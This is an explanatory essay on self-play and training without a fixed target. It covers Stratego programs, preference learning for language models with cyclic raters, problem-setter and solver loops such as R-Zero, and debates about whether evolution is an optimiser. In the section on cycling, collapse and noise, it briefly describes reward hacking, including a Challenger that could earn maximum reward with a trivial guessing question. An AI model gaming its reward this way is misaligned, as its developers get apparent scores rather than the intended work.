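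Savcı proves that, among weighted averages of past policies with the same average lag, one with a constant lag has the smallest maximum lag. He observed a link between maximum lag and failure but did not prove it. He also proves that GARIP converges if it starts near an equilibrium that gives every move a nonzero probability. He conjectures that it converges from any starting point when the pull is weak, but it can fail when the pull is strong. In some larger games, the policy and its average settled at the same point, which had an exploitability of about 0.1.

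The board-game experiments tested when such a pull helps. After training each policy, Savcı froze it and trained an attacker against it. The table gives the attackers' average win rates, so lower numbers are better.

| Game | Plain self-play | Fixed reference | Periodic resets | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
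| Hex | 93% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Savcı concludes that a moving reference helps only where plain self-play cycles. In Animal Shogi, a miniature form of shogi, plain self-play became steadily harder to exploit during training, and its final policy beat the running-average policy in 59% of direct games. The pull toward the reference only weakened play there. In Connect Four and Othello, plain self-play remained easy to exploit throughout, and the moving references helped greatly.

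The experiments don't show directly that plain self-play was cycling in those two games. A learner that was stuck, or that had one permanent blind spot, would also remain easy to exploit. Plain self-play remained just as exploitable in Hex, but Savcı attributes this to a learner too weak for the game. The conclusion therefore rests on only one game where plain self-play clearly converged. As in Chinese chess, attackers that win less than half their games are not close to best responses, so the lowest figures are a poor measure of true exploitability. Savcı also tested R-NaD only with fixed settings, not with DeepNash's full training schedule.

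### Ataraxos beats the best human player

Ataraxos, developed by Sokota and colleagues in a university group, has succeeded DeepNash as the strongest Stratego program. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had held first place in the rankings for more than 600 weeks, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against players who wanted to try it.

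Ataraxos also uses a pull towards a reference, but the reference is fixed and the pull weakens during training. For moves, the reference is to choose a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. Training begins with a strong pull and large updates, and later uses a weak pull and small ones. Sokota and colleagues found that the program remained underdeveloped when they weakened the pull too slowly. If they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play lost its randomness. It then struggled to learn more and was often easy to exploit.

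The program also searches before each move, which DeepNash did not. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out possible continuations for a sample of these guesses. It then makes one more damped update to its policy for that decision. Search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty that keeps this update close to the trained policy, the rating fell to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then overfits to quirks of its own network, which other opponents don't share.

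The match against Niemeijer tested exploitability better than DeepNash's games on Gravon. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, he had three weeks to prepare between games, and he earned money for wins and draws. In Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego with 8 pieces a side, he played 50 games against the program without search and then 50 against the full version. He lost the first series by 21 wins to 26 and the second by 14 to 31, despite his practice. Still, 20 or even 100 games give a human far less chance to find a blind spot than the ring attacker had in training against KataGo for roughly a million games.

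Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. They based this partly on the recollection of one of DeepNash's creators that training took two to three months. DeepNash learned from about 5.5 billion games and Ataraxos from about 160 million. Both programs damp their updates, so the saving must come from differences in how they do this or from other changes, such as a much faster simulator.

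The computation the two remedies need is harder to compare, because AlphaStar and DeepNash played different games. AlphaStar's twelve agents each used 32 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, for 44 days, or about 17,000 chip-days in total. DeepNash used 1,024 TPU nodes, or between 61,000 and 92,000 node-days if the recollection is right. Damping avoids the need for a league of opponents, but DeepNash still took a lot of computation to train.

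None of the convergence proofs covers the full programs. Robinson's theorem assumes exact best responses to exact averages, whereas AlphaStar's agents learned approximate responses to a mixture that favoured difficult opponents. R-NaD's proof assumes that each round settles and that the players can adjust their policy in every situation separately. A neural network doesn't allow such separate adjustments. Sokota and colleagues give this as one reason why Ataraxos can safely make a larger update during search than during training, since an update during search affects only the current decision.

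## Language models trained against moving judges and moving partners

A language model first learns to predict text. In a second stage, people or other models judge its answers, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. With human judges, this stage is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It looks like a search with a fixed score, but Fowler's made-up raters, who want light prose after reading jargon and jargon after reading light prose, show that it need not be. Take one light passage and one dense passage on the same subject:

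1. The model has been writing jargon. The raters score the light passage above the dense one, and training moves the model towards light prose.
2. The model now writes light prose. The raters score the same dense passage above the same light one, and training moves the model back.
3. A fixed score would have to put the light passage both above and below the dense one. No score can do this, so the training has no fixed target.

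The model's style may still settle. Let x be how much denser than average its prose is, and let m be the same measure for what the raters have read lately. Suppose training changes x at a rate of −m, while m catches up with x at a rate of a(x − m). If the raters' taste adjusts quickly, with a = 1, each full swing is only about 3% as large as the one before, and the model soon writes prose of average density. If their taste adjusts slowly, with a = 0.1, each swing is 37% as large as the last. The model would keep swinging for ever if every round of training moved it all the way to the style the raters had just asked for.

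### Three raters and three answers

Fowler's raters have a consistent ranking at any one moment, but that ranking changes over time. A group can also lack a consistent ranking at a single moment, even if each rater has one. Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C to the same question.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

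Three judges can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. A reward model can't represent this cycle because it gives each answer a single score. It usually uses the same formula as the Elo system, called Bradley–Terry, in which the difference between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other.

With equal numbers of each type of rater, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so a slight imbalance determines which answer scores highest. If 34% of raters are of the first type and 33% are of each other type, A gets the highest score, and a model that only maximises the score will always answer A. If the extra 1% belongs to the second type, the model will always answer B. In either case, about two thirds of raters would prefer a different answer.

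Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use a similar example to argue for a different goal. They train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. They look for the policy that does best against its most damaging opponent, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each side tries to give the preferred answer. With equal numbers of each type of rater, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. With 34% of the first type, it gives A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%, so a small change in the raters causes only a small change in the policy.

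Munos and colleagues consider this mixture better aligned with the diversity of human preferences. It treats the three groups more evenly, but each user still receives a single answer, and about two thirds of raters would have preferred another.

They also point out that a reward model depends on which answers the language model was producing when the raters compared them. With cyclic preferences, this can create a moving target even if the raters never change their minds. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the model nearly always answers A, so almost every comparison between different answers involves A. The fitted scores then rank C above A and A above B, and training moves the model to C. If its developers collect new comparisons and fit a new reward model, B ranks highest, and after another round A does. Each reward model is a fixed target, but successive reward models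 cycle. Keeping the old comparisons in the data would slow this down, much as fictitious play does by responding to the whole past. A preference model avoids the problem in principle, because how often people prefer A to B doesn't depend on how often the model gives either answer. With limited data, it may still be less accurate for answers the model rarely gives.

### Looking for the equilibrium

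*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes SPPO, a method of searching for the same equilibrium. In each round, the model writes several answers to every prompt, and a judge estimates how often each answer beats the others. Training then aims to multiply each answer's probability by e^(η(P − ½)), where P is its win rate and η sets the size of the update. With η = 1, an answer that wins 70% of the time should become about 22% more likely, and one that wins 40% about 10% less likely. The next round starts from the updated model, so the opponent changes each round.

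This approximates the multiplicative weights update. In the three-answer example, exact updates would therefore make the current model spiral outwards from equal thirds, while the average of all past models can still approach the equilibrium if η is small enough. Near equal thirds, with η = 1, each lap of the spiral takes about 65 rounds and increases the distance from the equilibrium by about 35%, so a run of a few rounds would show almost none of this.

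Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using 60,000 prompts and a judge with 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the trained model won 28.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, more than 11 percentage points higher than the starting model. This shows that the model improved against a fixed opponent, but not that it had come near the equilibrium.

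Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD, adds a pull towards a reference policy, as DeepNash did in Stratego. Before each update, it blends the current policy π with the reference μ to form an opponent. The opponent's policy is proportional to π^(1−ητ)μ^(ητ), where τ sets the strength of the pull. The algorithm then raises the probability of answers that beat this opponent. In a summarisation experiment, a model trained against an opponent with a 12.5% weight on the reference beat a model trained against its own latest version in 59% of comparisons, and a model trained only against the reference in 84%. Munos and colleagues present the results as an illustration and did not tune each method separately.

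### Guarantees for the average and for the latest model

SPPO's theorem covers only the time average, a mixture of all the past models, whose exploitability after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T. In practice, people use the last model instead. According to *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), the guarantee for a related method, SPO, also covers only a uniform mixture of all its policies.

Some descriptions of these methods make the guarantee sound stronger than it is. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in a single framework SPPO and methods in which a model learns to imitate human answers by competing with its earlier versions. They say in the abstract that self-play fine-tuning will converge to its equilibrium, but their theorem bounds the error of the average policy paired with the average reward function, while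 their algorithm returns the last policy. They acknowledge this mismatch as a limitation and say that a result about the last policy would need stronger assumptions.

Nash-MD guarantees that its last iterate converges to the equilibrium. After T rounds, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the last policy and the equilibrium policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds, though actual convergence may be faster.

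The equilibrium in this theorem also belongs to a game that includes the pull towards the reference. Suppose the reference in the three-answer example gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With τ = 0.1, the policy would settle at about 63% A, 7% B and 30% C, and always answering C would beat it in 59% of comparisons. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) claims last-iterate convergence to an equilibrium of the original game, which does not include the pull. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) adapts the look-ahead step that turned the xy game's outward spiral inwards.

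The Nash-MD proof assumes a table with a separately adjustable probability for every possible answer. For answers of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the table would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries. A language model has far fewer parameters and, like DeepNash's network, can't adjust each probability separately. The proof therefore shows that the update rule can settle, unlike SPPO's rule, which doesn't settle even in a game with three answers. It doesn't show that a language model trained with the Nash-MD rule will settle.

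### How often judges are intransitive

This matters in practice only if real judges have cyclic preferences. The evidence about people is old and rather indirect. Wu and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 finding that people's choices could be inconsistent, while Munos and colleagues call it a long-standing question whether individuals have intransitive preferences at all. A group can have them even if none of its members do, as in the example of the three raters.

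Wu and colleagues also mention a finding by Munos and colleagues that models that compared two answers side by side predicted preferences more accurately than models that scored each answer separately. Cyclic preferences could explain this, but a single score per answer can also fail when the ranking is consistent, for example if A narrowly beats B and B narrowly beats C, yet A beats C almost every time.

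Researchers can test model judges more easily. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) has a language model compare three other models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time, and counts how often the three verdicts are inconsistent. It also measures how far the judge departs from transitivity, because the count treats a near tie like a clear reversal. If a judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, a 49% preference for A over C counts as a violation just as 0% does. *ELSPR* (2025) calls the intransitivity of even advanced judges such as GPT-4 significant, and reports that an earlier attempt to reduce it with six prompt templates had limited success.

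A count of inconsistent verdicts is weak evidence of cycling unless one knows how many arose by chance. A judge that compared three answers in pairs by tossing a coin would produce a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. A judge comparing three answers of nearly equal quality can therefore produce many circles without any stable pattern that training could follow.

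In the comparison table from Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment, three models happen to form a cycle. The model trained with ordinary RLHF beat the one trained by plain self-play in 51.1% of comparisons, the self-play model beat one built by averaging past policies in 51.2%, and the averaged model beat the RLHF model in 51.0%. Even the largest of these leads would exceed one standard error only with more than about 1,700 comparisons per pair. The three strongest models in the table, all trained with Nash-MD, have a clear order, and each beat every model below it.

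### One model sets problems for another

The methods so far need a judge. A newer kind of self-play has one model write problems and another solve them, so the training data adapt to the solver. R-Zero, a method from 2025, is a well-known example. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe its loop, which starts with two copies of the same language model, a Challenger and a Solver:

1. The Solver stays fixed while the Challenger learns to write questions. The Solver answers each question several times, and s is the share of its answers that agree with the most common one. The Challenger earns the smaller of s and 1 − s, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.
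2. The Challenger stays fixed and writes a new set of questions. The Solver trains on them, with its own most common answer to each question serving as the correct one.
3. The loop starts again with the updated Solver.

If the Solver answers a question ten times and five answers agree, the Challenger receives the maximum reward, 0.5. If nine agree, it receives 0.1. Once the Solver answers a question reliably, that question earns the Challenger little reward, so its target moves and it has to find other questions. The game is not zero-sum, because the Challenger gains most when the Solver is unsure and gains nothing when the Solver consistently gives the same wrong answer. The convergence theorems for zero-sum games therefore don't apply.

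In three rounds, R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 42.6 to 49.1 on seven mathematics benchmarks. By the fifth round, the score had fallen back to 42.9. Li and colleagues describe R-Zero as collapsing on a larger, 8-billion-parameter model too, but the loss there was mild. That model's average rose from 49.2 to 54.7 in three rounds and was still 53.1 after five.

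Li and colleagues attribute the decline to a "diversity illusion". R-Zero's penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to the topics of earlier rounds without losing any reward. The penalty also compares only wording, so it treats a question about chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 28 legs as different from one about bicycles and cars, 10 vehicles with 28 wheels, even though the Solver needs the same two equations for both. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether new questions were equivalent to any of the most similar ones from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%.

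They call this "cross-iteration mode cycling", but the figures don't establish that types of question disappeared and came back. The store of earlier questions grows every round, which makes a match more likely. If a Challenger drew 1,000 questions per round at random from the same 1,000 types, 63% would match an earlier question after one round and 86% after two, even though the way it chose questions had not changed. Questions within a single round of R-Zero also became more alike, and the Challenger's output stayed low in entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. These results suggest that the Challenger's range of questions narrowed and stayed narrow. Demonstrating a cycle would require comparing each round with every earlier one separately and finding, for example, that the fifth round was more similar to the first than the third was.

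### Giving the problem-setter a memory

R-Diverse changes the loop in three ways. It keeps a record of all past questions and penalises the Challenger for repeating them. It compares the skills that questions require by having another model translate each question into a short Python program that solves it, then measuring how similar the programs are. It also takes 30% of the Solver's training data from earlier rounds, so that the Solver keeps training on old skills.

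The penalty for resembling past questions has two parts, each equal to half the amount by which a similarity score exceeds a threshold. The first part uses the similarity to the closest past question, with a threshold of 0.5, and the second uses the average similarity to all past questions, with a threshold of 0.25. A question with a maximum similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 would lose 0.2 plus 0.05, or 0.25, which is half the maximum reward.

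With these changes, the smaller model improved in every round and reached 52.6 on the mathematics benchmarks after five, while the larger one reached 56.5. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53% even though the store was growing. Removing the penalty and the old training data together lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, however, the larger model's score fell from 16.7 at the start to 12.2 after five rounds.

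Li and colleagues also ran what amounts to a time-shift experiment, giving 200 questions from each round to the Solvers from every round. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the five rounds.

| Questions from | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 3 | Solver after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| Round 3 | 47.5 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| Round 5 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.5 |

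Later Solvers did better on questions from each of these rounds, and later questions were harder for each Solver. This is the pattern of an arms race, and the Solver showed no sign of forgetting its early skills. With 200 questions, the standard error of each figure is about 3.5 points, so the smaller differences could be chance. GPT-4o supplied the reference answers, and some of the apparent difficulty of later questions may come from its mistakes or from badly posed questions.

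Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, use the same kind of memory in a system whose problems are small interactive programs, called environments, such as word games or tasks that require tools. One language model both writes these environments and learns to solve them. It also writes a hint for each one, and its reward as designer is the solver's score with the hint minus the score without it. If the solver scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without, the designer's reward is 0.5. The reward is zero for an impossible environment, because the hint doesn't help, and for one that the solver can already solve. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the best training on a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found that the memory of earlier environments and the use of documents from a large text collection as raw material were both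 critical to success. The documents bring in outside information, which a model that only questions itself lacks.

### Self-play on games

The rules of a game determine who has won, so the result doesn't depend on a judge or majority vote that could be wrong. SPIRAL, another method from 2025, had a language model play both sides of three text games. In the comparison by Li, He and colleagues, SPIRAL raised the smaller Qwen model's mathematics average from 42.6 to 47.0, somewhat less than R-Zero's best result.

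*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to many more games. A language model wrote 26 new ones within fixed templates that let it change the rules of play but not the code that awards points. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers discarded games in which the two versions gave different results. With changes to rules, board size and notation, they had 336 variants.

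Their final model scored an average of 64.9 on 13 reasoning benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for the model it started from. Most of this gain came from imitating a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which had first played the games against itself. Imitation raised the average to 62.5, and the smaller model's own self-play added the remaining 2.4 points. Imitating the same teacher on an equal amount of reasoning data without games gave 60.8, so the games added 1.7 points at that stage.

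These benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether the players were cycling. They measure whether practice at games carries over to other reasoning, which it might do even if the model's strategies in a betting game cycled. The model's results against itself can't show improvement either, as in the Red Queen's race. Testing for cycling would require matches between versions from different stages of training, as in AlphaStar's league.

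### Cycling, collapse, reward hacking and noise

A model that gets worse during self-play may be cycling, but other failures can produce the same decline. The following signs help tell them apart.

| Failure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Cycling | Behaviour that had disappeared comes back, or an old opponent starts winning again |
| Collapse | The variety of questions or answers shrinks and does not recover |
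| Reward hacking | The training reward rises while independent measures of quality fall |
| Noise | The difference disappears with more comparisons or in a repeated run |

Noise in the judge can do lasting damage if training amplifies it. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that SPPO becomes unstable when its judge gives one answer a high win rate over another that means the same thing. If the judge gives one of two equivalent answers a 95% win rate, an update with η = 1 makes that answer about 57% more likely and the other about 36% less likely. *S-SPPO* proposes reducing the judge's confidence when two answers are close in meaning.

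Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended, can happen even when the reward is fixed. Wu and colleagues report that models trained with two rival methods tended to get worse on other benchmarks as they were trained for the small judge's approval, which is consistent with reward hacking. R-Zero's reward can also be hacked. A Challenger could earn the maximum by asking "Am I thinking of 1 or 2?", because the Solver's guesses would split evenly. The Solver would then learn to give whichever answer happened to be more common. It is unclear whether this contributed to R-Zero's decline.

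A training objective can also stop distinguishing good models from bad ones, as contests did for the evolving populations that won all of them. In SPIN, an early form of self-play for language models, the model learns to rate human answers above its own previous answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *SPACE* that SPIN's average score peaked in the second round and then declined. They explain that when the model's answers match the human ones, the difference between their ratings is zero whatever the model's parameters are, so the objective can't guide training. Their method rates each kind of answer separately, which keeps the objective informative, and it didn't show the same decline. In the tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues on imitation, however, SPIN's average over four benchmarks rose through all three rounds for two models and fell by less than 0.1 points in the last round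 for a third.

The evidence for cycling in language models is weak so far. Theory shows that cyclic preferences would make some of these methods cycle, and Core War programs written by a language model did beat one another in circles. In R-Zero, the best-documented case of decline, the results fit collapse better than cycling, because the questions became more alike within each round as well as between rounds. Five rounds are also too few to settle the matter. Each round in Li, He and colleagues' set-up trains the Challenger for 5 steps and the Solver for 15, and a score that has risen and fallen once could be partway through a cycle or heading for a permanent low.

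## Whether a process without a fixed target counts as an optimiser

Fowler brought up the lizards because he doubted that evolution is an optimiser in the sense used in AI safety research. He took his definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. His argument in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* has four steps:

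1. A system is an optimiser if it internally searches a range of possibilities for those that score highly on an objective function, and it contains an explicit representation of that function.
2. Evolution contains no such representation. A programmer can point to the loss function that trains a neural network, but nothing in nature spells out what fitness is.
3. Evolution could not contain one, because the direction of selection depends on the organisms that are evolving as well as on their surroundings. Selection can therefore loop, and no single function rises all the way round a loop.
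4. Evolution therefore doesn't fit the definition, although Hubinger and colleagues count it as an example of optimisation.

Fowler added an argument he considered weaker, that a person who designs a bottle cap is separate from the cap, whereas no separate system does the evolving.

The third step is too strong, because a program can store the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors, check them before every update and still cycle forever. The program has an explicit objective, which scores a move against an opponent's move. Cycling rules out only a single score that depends on the state alone and rises with every step. The second step doesn't rely on the third, so Fowler could still be right that evolution has no explicit objective.

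### What the replies changed

Byrnes objected that the two things in any analogy differ, so a difference matters only if it undermines the conclusion someone draws. Writers on AI risk often cite evolution because humans care about love, friendship and beauty but mostly not about their genetic fitness. Byrnes replied that these drives were stable local optima in early human evolution, so cycles elsewhere do not affect the argument.

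He also doubted that an explicit objective makes any difference. He gave the example of a line of code that replaces y with y(1.5 − xy²/2). Repeating it brings y closer to 1/√x, so it minimises the gap between x and 1/y², but the code never computes that gap. With x = 4 and a starting value of y = 0.3, the next values are 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and then almost exactly 0.5. A program that calculated the gap but made the same updates would behave identically.

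Byrnes suspected that Hubinger and colleagues had required an explicit objective to keep their definition of an optimiser from covering everything. Any object maximises some function, such as one that equals 1 for that exact object and 0 for everything else, so under a loose definition a rock would be an optimiser. He suggested a slightly weaker requirement, that the objective be fairly easy to work out by inspecting the mechanism, without first running the whole process to see where it ends.

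The AlphaZero example persuaded Fowler most. He agreed that its training is optimisation under any reasonable definition and that similar training on another game could cycle. The only difference he still saw was that a programmer can edit the rule for checkmate in AlphaZero's program, whereas redirecting evolution means changing the environment. That affects how easily someone can redirect the process, but not whether it will settle. Fowler gave up the idea that evolution is fundamentally unlike other optimisers, and agreed that its cycles don't count against the arguments about AI risk he had mentioned. He still thought the requirement of an explicit internal representation needed changing.

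Garcia proposed a compromise: evolution optimises locally, even if not globally. While the environment changes slowly enough, the variation in each generation works like an estimate of the local slope, which the population follows. He cited horseshoe crabs and coelacanths as species that have found very stable optima. His account fits the crabs well but is less useful for rock-paper-scissors, where the population changes its own environment as fast as it adapts.

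In a later essay, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes himself set limits on the analogy. He accepts evolution as an example of what is possible for learning algorithms in general, but he doesn't think it reveals much about how a particular algorithm will behave. He compares AI training instead to the learning a person does within one lifetime.

### A cycle as the target

The AI safety writer Alex Flint defined optimisation by what a system does. On his definition, a system optimises if it reliably moves from a large set of starting states to a much smaller set of target states. The target set can contain more than one state, so it can be a cycle.

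We can add a weak force to the xy game that pushes the pair towards the circle of radius 1. Then x changes at a rate of 0.1x(1 − x² − y²) − y, and y at a rate of 0.1y(1 − x² − y²) + x. From every starting point except the origin, the pair approaches the circle, and once it is close, each lap cuts the remaining gap to about 28% of its previous size. The pair keeps going round for ever, and if something knocks it off the circle, it comes back.

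This game has no potential function, but each player follows the slope of an explicit payoff. The first player's is 0.1(x²/2 − x⁴/4 − x²y²/2) − xy, and the second player's is 0.1(y²/2 − y⁴/4 − x²y²/2) + xy. The quantity (x² + y² − 1)² also improves steadily, falling until the pair reaches the circle. It is 0 everywhere on the circle, so it can't be used to rank one point of the cycle above another.

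The table compares three tests of an optimiser on five processes.

| Process | Explicit objective | Height map | Reliably reaches a small set of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to x, kept only if they lower x² | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Byrnes's line of code | No | Yes | Yes |
| The xy game in continuous time | One per player, if the program computes them | No | No |
| The game with a stable cycle | One per player, if the program computes them | No | Yes |
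| Selection in rock-paper-scissors with w = l | No | No | No |

The xy game fails Flint's test because the pair stays on whichever circle it starts on. Some odd things would also count as optimisers under the test, such as a pendulum clock, which returns to its regular swing after a nudge.

Which test to use depends on the claim being made, as Byrnes's first objection implies. Flint's test is the right one for finding out whether a process will recover from interference. It cannot show that later designs are better than earlier ones, because that requires a ranking, and the states on a cycle have none.

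### Mean fitness and Fisher's theorem

Biologists have long debated a similar question, whether natural selection maximises fitness. According to Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, evolutionary ecologists often assume that it does and state this as a premise in their textbooks, but most population geneticists doubt that the assumption can be justified.

Geneticists have good reasons to doubt that selection always maximises fitness. Mean fitness rises to a maximum in models with one gene, random mating, fixed fitnesses and selection only on survival. But in 1964 Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak. Parents pass on genes in new combinations, so a gene that helped a parent may harm its offspring. In 1967 Sacks showed that when fitness depends on how common each type is, a population can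 settle at a minimum of fitness.

Ronald Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection" seems to contradict these results. Under the theorem, mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness (strictly, the part that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes). Because a variance is never negative, this seems to imply that mean fitness can never fall.

The simplest version is true in that sense. Suppose each type has a fixed fitness and produces only offspring of its own type. Mean fitness then rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If half the population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the mean should rise by 1/6. After one generation, the fitter type makes up two thirds of the population and the mean is 5/3, which is an increase of 1/6.

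In the general theorem, Fisher gave each gene variant an average effect on fitness and calculated how mean fitness would change if those effects stayed the same while the variants' frequencies changed. The effects often change too, so the theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness, as George Price pointed out in 1972.

Rock-paper-scissors with w = l = 1 shows how large the missing part can be. When rock, paper and scissors have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their fitnesses are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and the variance in fitness is 0.04. Fisher's partial change is therefore an increase of 0.04 per unit of time. But as paper spreads, the fitnesses change in a way that lowers the mean at the same rate, so the mean stays at 0 even though the theorem holds at every moment.

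Some theorists have read Fisher's partial change as the effect of natural selection alone and attributed the rest to other causes. Birch rejects this because selection changes the frequencies, which in turn change the average effects. In rock-paper-scissors, selection causes both the gain and the loss. Samir Okasha suggested limiting the claim to selection in a constant environment, where a gene's environment includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that when fitness depends on frequency, selection can't act without changing that environment.

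One could instead ask whether each individual does as well as it can given what the others do, as at a Nash equilibrium. This can be true even when mean fitness is low. Byrnes uses the same idea in his essay when he imagines a designer who wants each human to be near a local maximum of genetic fitness, with the rest of the species held fixed. But a population may not move towards such a state. In rock-paper-scissors with l greater than w, an equal split among the three strategies is an equilibrium, but the population spirals away from it.

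Inheritance can also keep individuals from reaching the best available form. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. Parents with one copy each will have some children with two copies and some with none, so selection can't give everyone the best combination. Peter Hammerstein compared such states to temporary stops on a streetcar line, which a population may leave once a suitable mutation arises. Birch notes that this requires flexible genetics and a selective environment that stays the same long enough, and theory alone can't establish either. He recommends looking for conditions under which selection maximises something, then checking whether they held for a particular trait.

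### When selection has something to maximise

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, derived such a condition. Let ρ(X, E) be the long-run growth rate of a rare type with traits X in an environment E, which includes everything outside the individual, such as other members of its species. Leaving aside lasting genetic constraints like the sickle-cell case, they ask when there is a function ψ(X) that evolution maximises whatever range of traits is available. The answer is that two functions ψ and φ must exist such that

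ρ(X, E) has the same sign as ψ(X) + φ(E)

in every environment that the evolving populations can produce. Here ψ measures how well a type copes, and φ measures how favourable the environment is. The environment may change as the population evolves, but it can only become easier or harder for every type together. It can't reverse their order.

Their first example is a bird species with a limited number of nest sites. Birds with a site breed, and old and young survive the winter with the same probability. The survivors get sites at random, and those without a site disappear. Suppose there are 100 sites, each breeding bird raises three young and half of all birds survive the winter. Then 200 birds compete for the sites each spring. A rare mutant type that raises four young increases in number by 25% a year, and once it has taken over, 250 birds compete.

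Evolution here maximises the number of young a bird can raise, but each bird's chance of a site has fallen from 50% to 40%, so the average bird still leaves exactly one successor. Metz and colleagues show that whenever evolution maximises some function of a trait, it also minimises some measure of the environment's quality, so the winning type is the one that can persist in the worst environment.

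A population that lives on a single resource can fail the condition if its members differ in age or size. When the resource stays at a steady level, the type that can survive on the lowest level wins. But such populations can make the resource rise and fall, and the environment must then be described by a pattern of peaks and troughs instead of one number. A type that grows fast when food is plentiful might do best under one pattern, and a type that needs little food under another. Metz and colleagues conclude that evolution maximises nothing in such a population, except in very special cases.

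Fluctuations don't always have this effect. In another of their models, evolution still maximises ln(a)/b, where a is reproduction in uncrowded conditions and b is sensitivity to crowding. This ranking of types stays fixed even when the population fluctuates chaotically. A type with a = 8 and b = 1.2 scores 1.73 and replaces one with a = 20 and b = 2, which scores 1.50.

The condition also gives a simple test based on which types can invade which. If type A can invade a population of type B, then B must not be able to invade a population of A. And if A can invade B and B can invade C, then A must be able to invade C. Rock-paper-scissors fails the second requirement. The lizard payoffs that Friedman and colleagues estimated fail the first, because each colour can spread when it is rare.

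Metz and colleagues believe that models in which evolution maximises some quantity are common in the literature mainly because biologists tend to build simple models. They think most kinds of feedback between a population and its environment rule out such a quantity.

### Programs that design their successors

Even with a fixed ranking, selection can fail to reach the top if offspring differ too much from their parents. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives the example of "survival of the flattest", in which a low, broad fitness peak beats a high, narrow one because fewer mutants fall off it. By Harris's formula, if ten traits mutate in steps about a third as wide as the narrow peak, a peak half as high but ten times as wide supports about twice the narrow peak's growth rate.

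Harris's main model concerns AI programs that design their successors, which may differ greatly from their parents. The possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. Humans set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power to give its successors, but they don't choose which successors it designs.

In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise. A single line of programs could have fitnesses of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on towards 0. Selection can't prevent this, because each generation has only one program and so there is nothing to choose between.

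It still isn't enough for every program to have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a successor as fit as itself. Suppose η is 0.1, and a program of fitness 2 has a 10% chance of producing an equally fit successor and a 90% chance of producing a useless one. The useful part of its line is multiplied by only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in each generation, so a program of fitness 1 that always reproduces itself will outgrow it.

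Harris therefore adds a stronger condition. Every program must have at least a chance η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. If the fitter program's 10% are locked copies, there are 0.2 of them per original program after one generation, but their number then doubles every generation. If the two programs start in equal numbers, the locked copies overtake the line of fitness 1 in the fourth generation and make up 99% of the population by the tenth.

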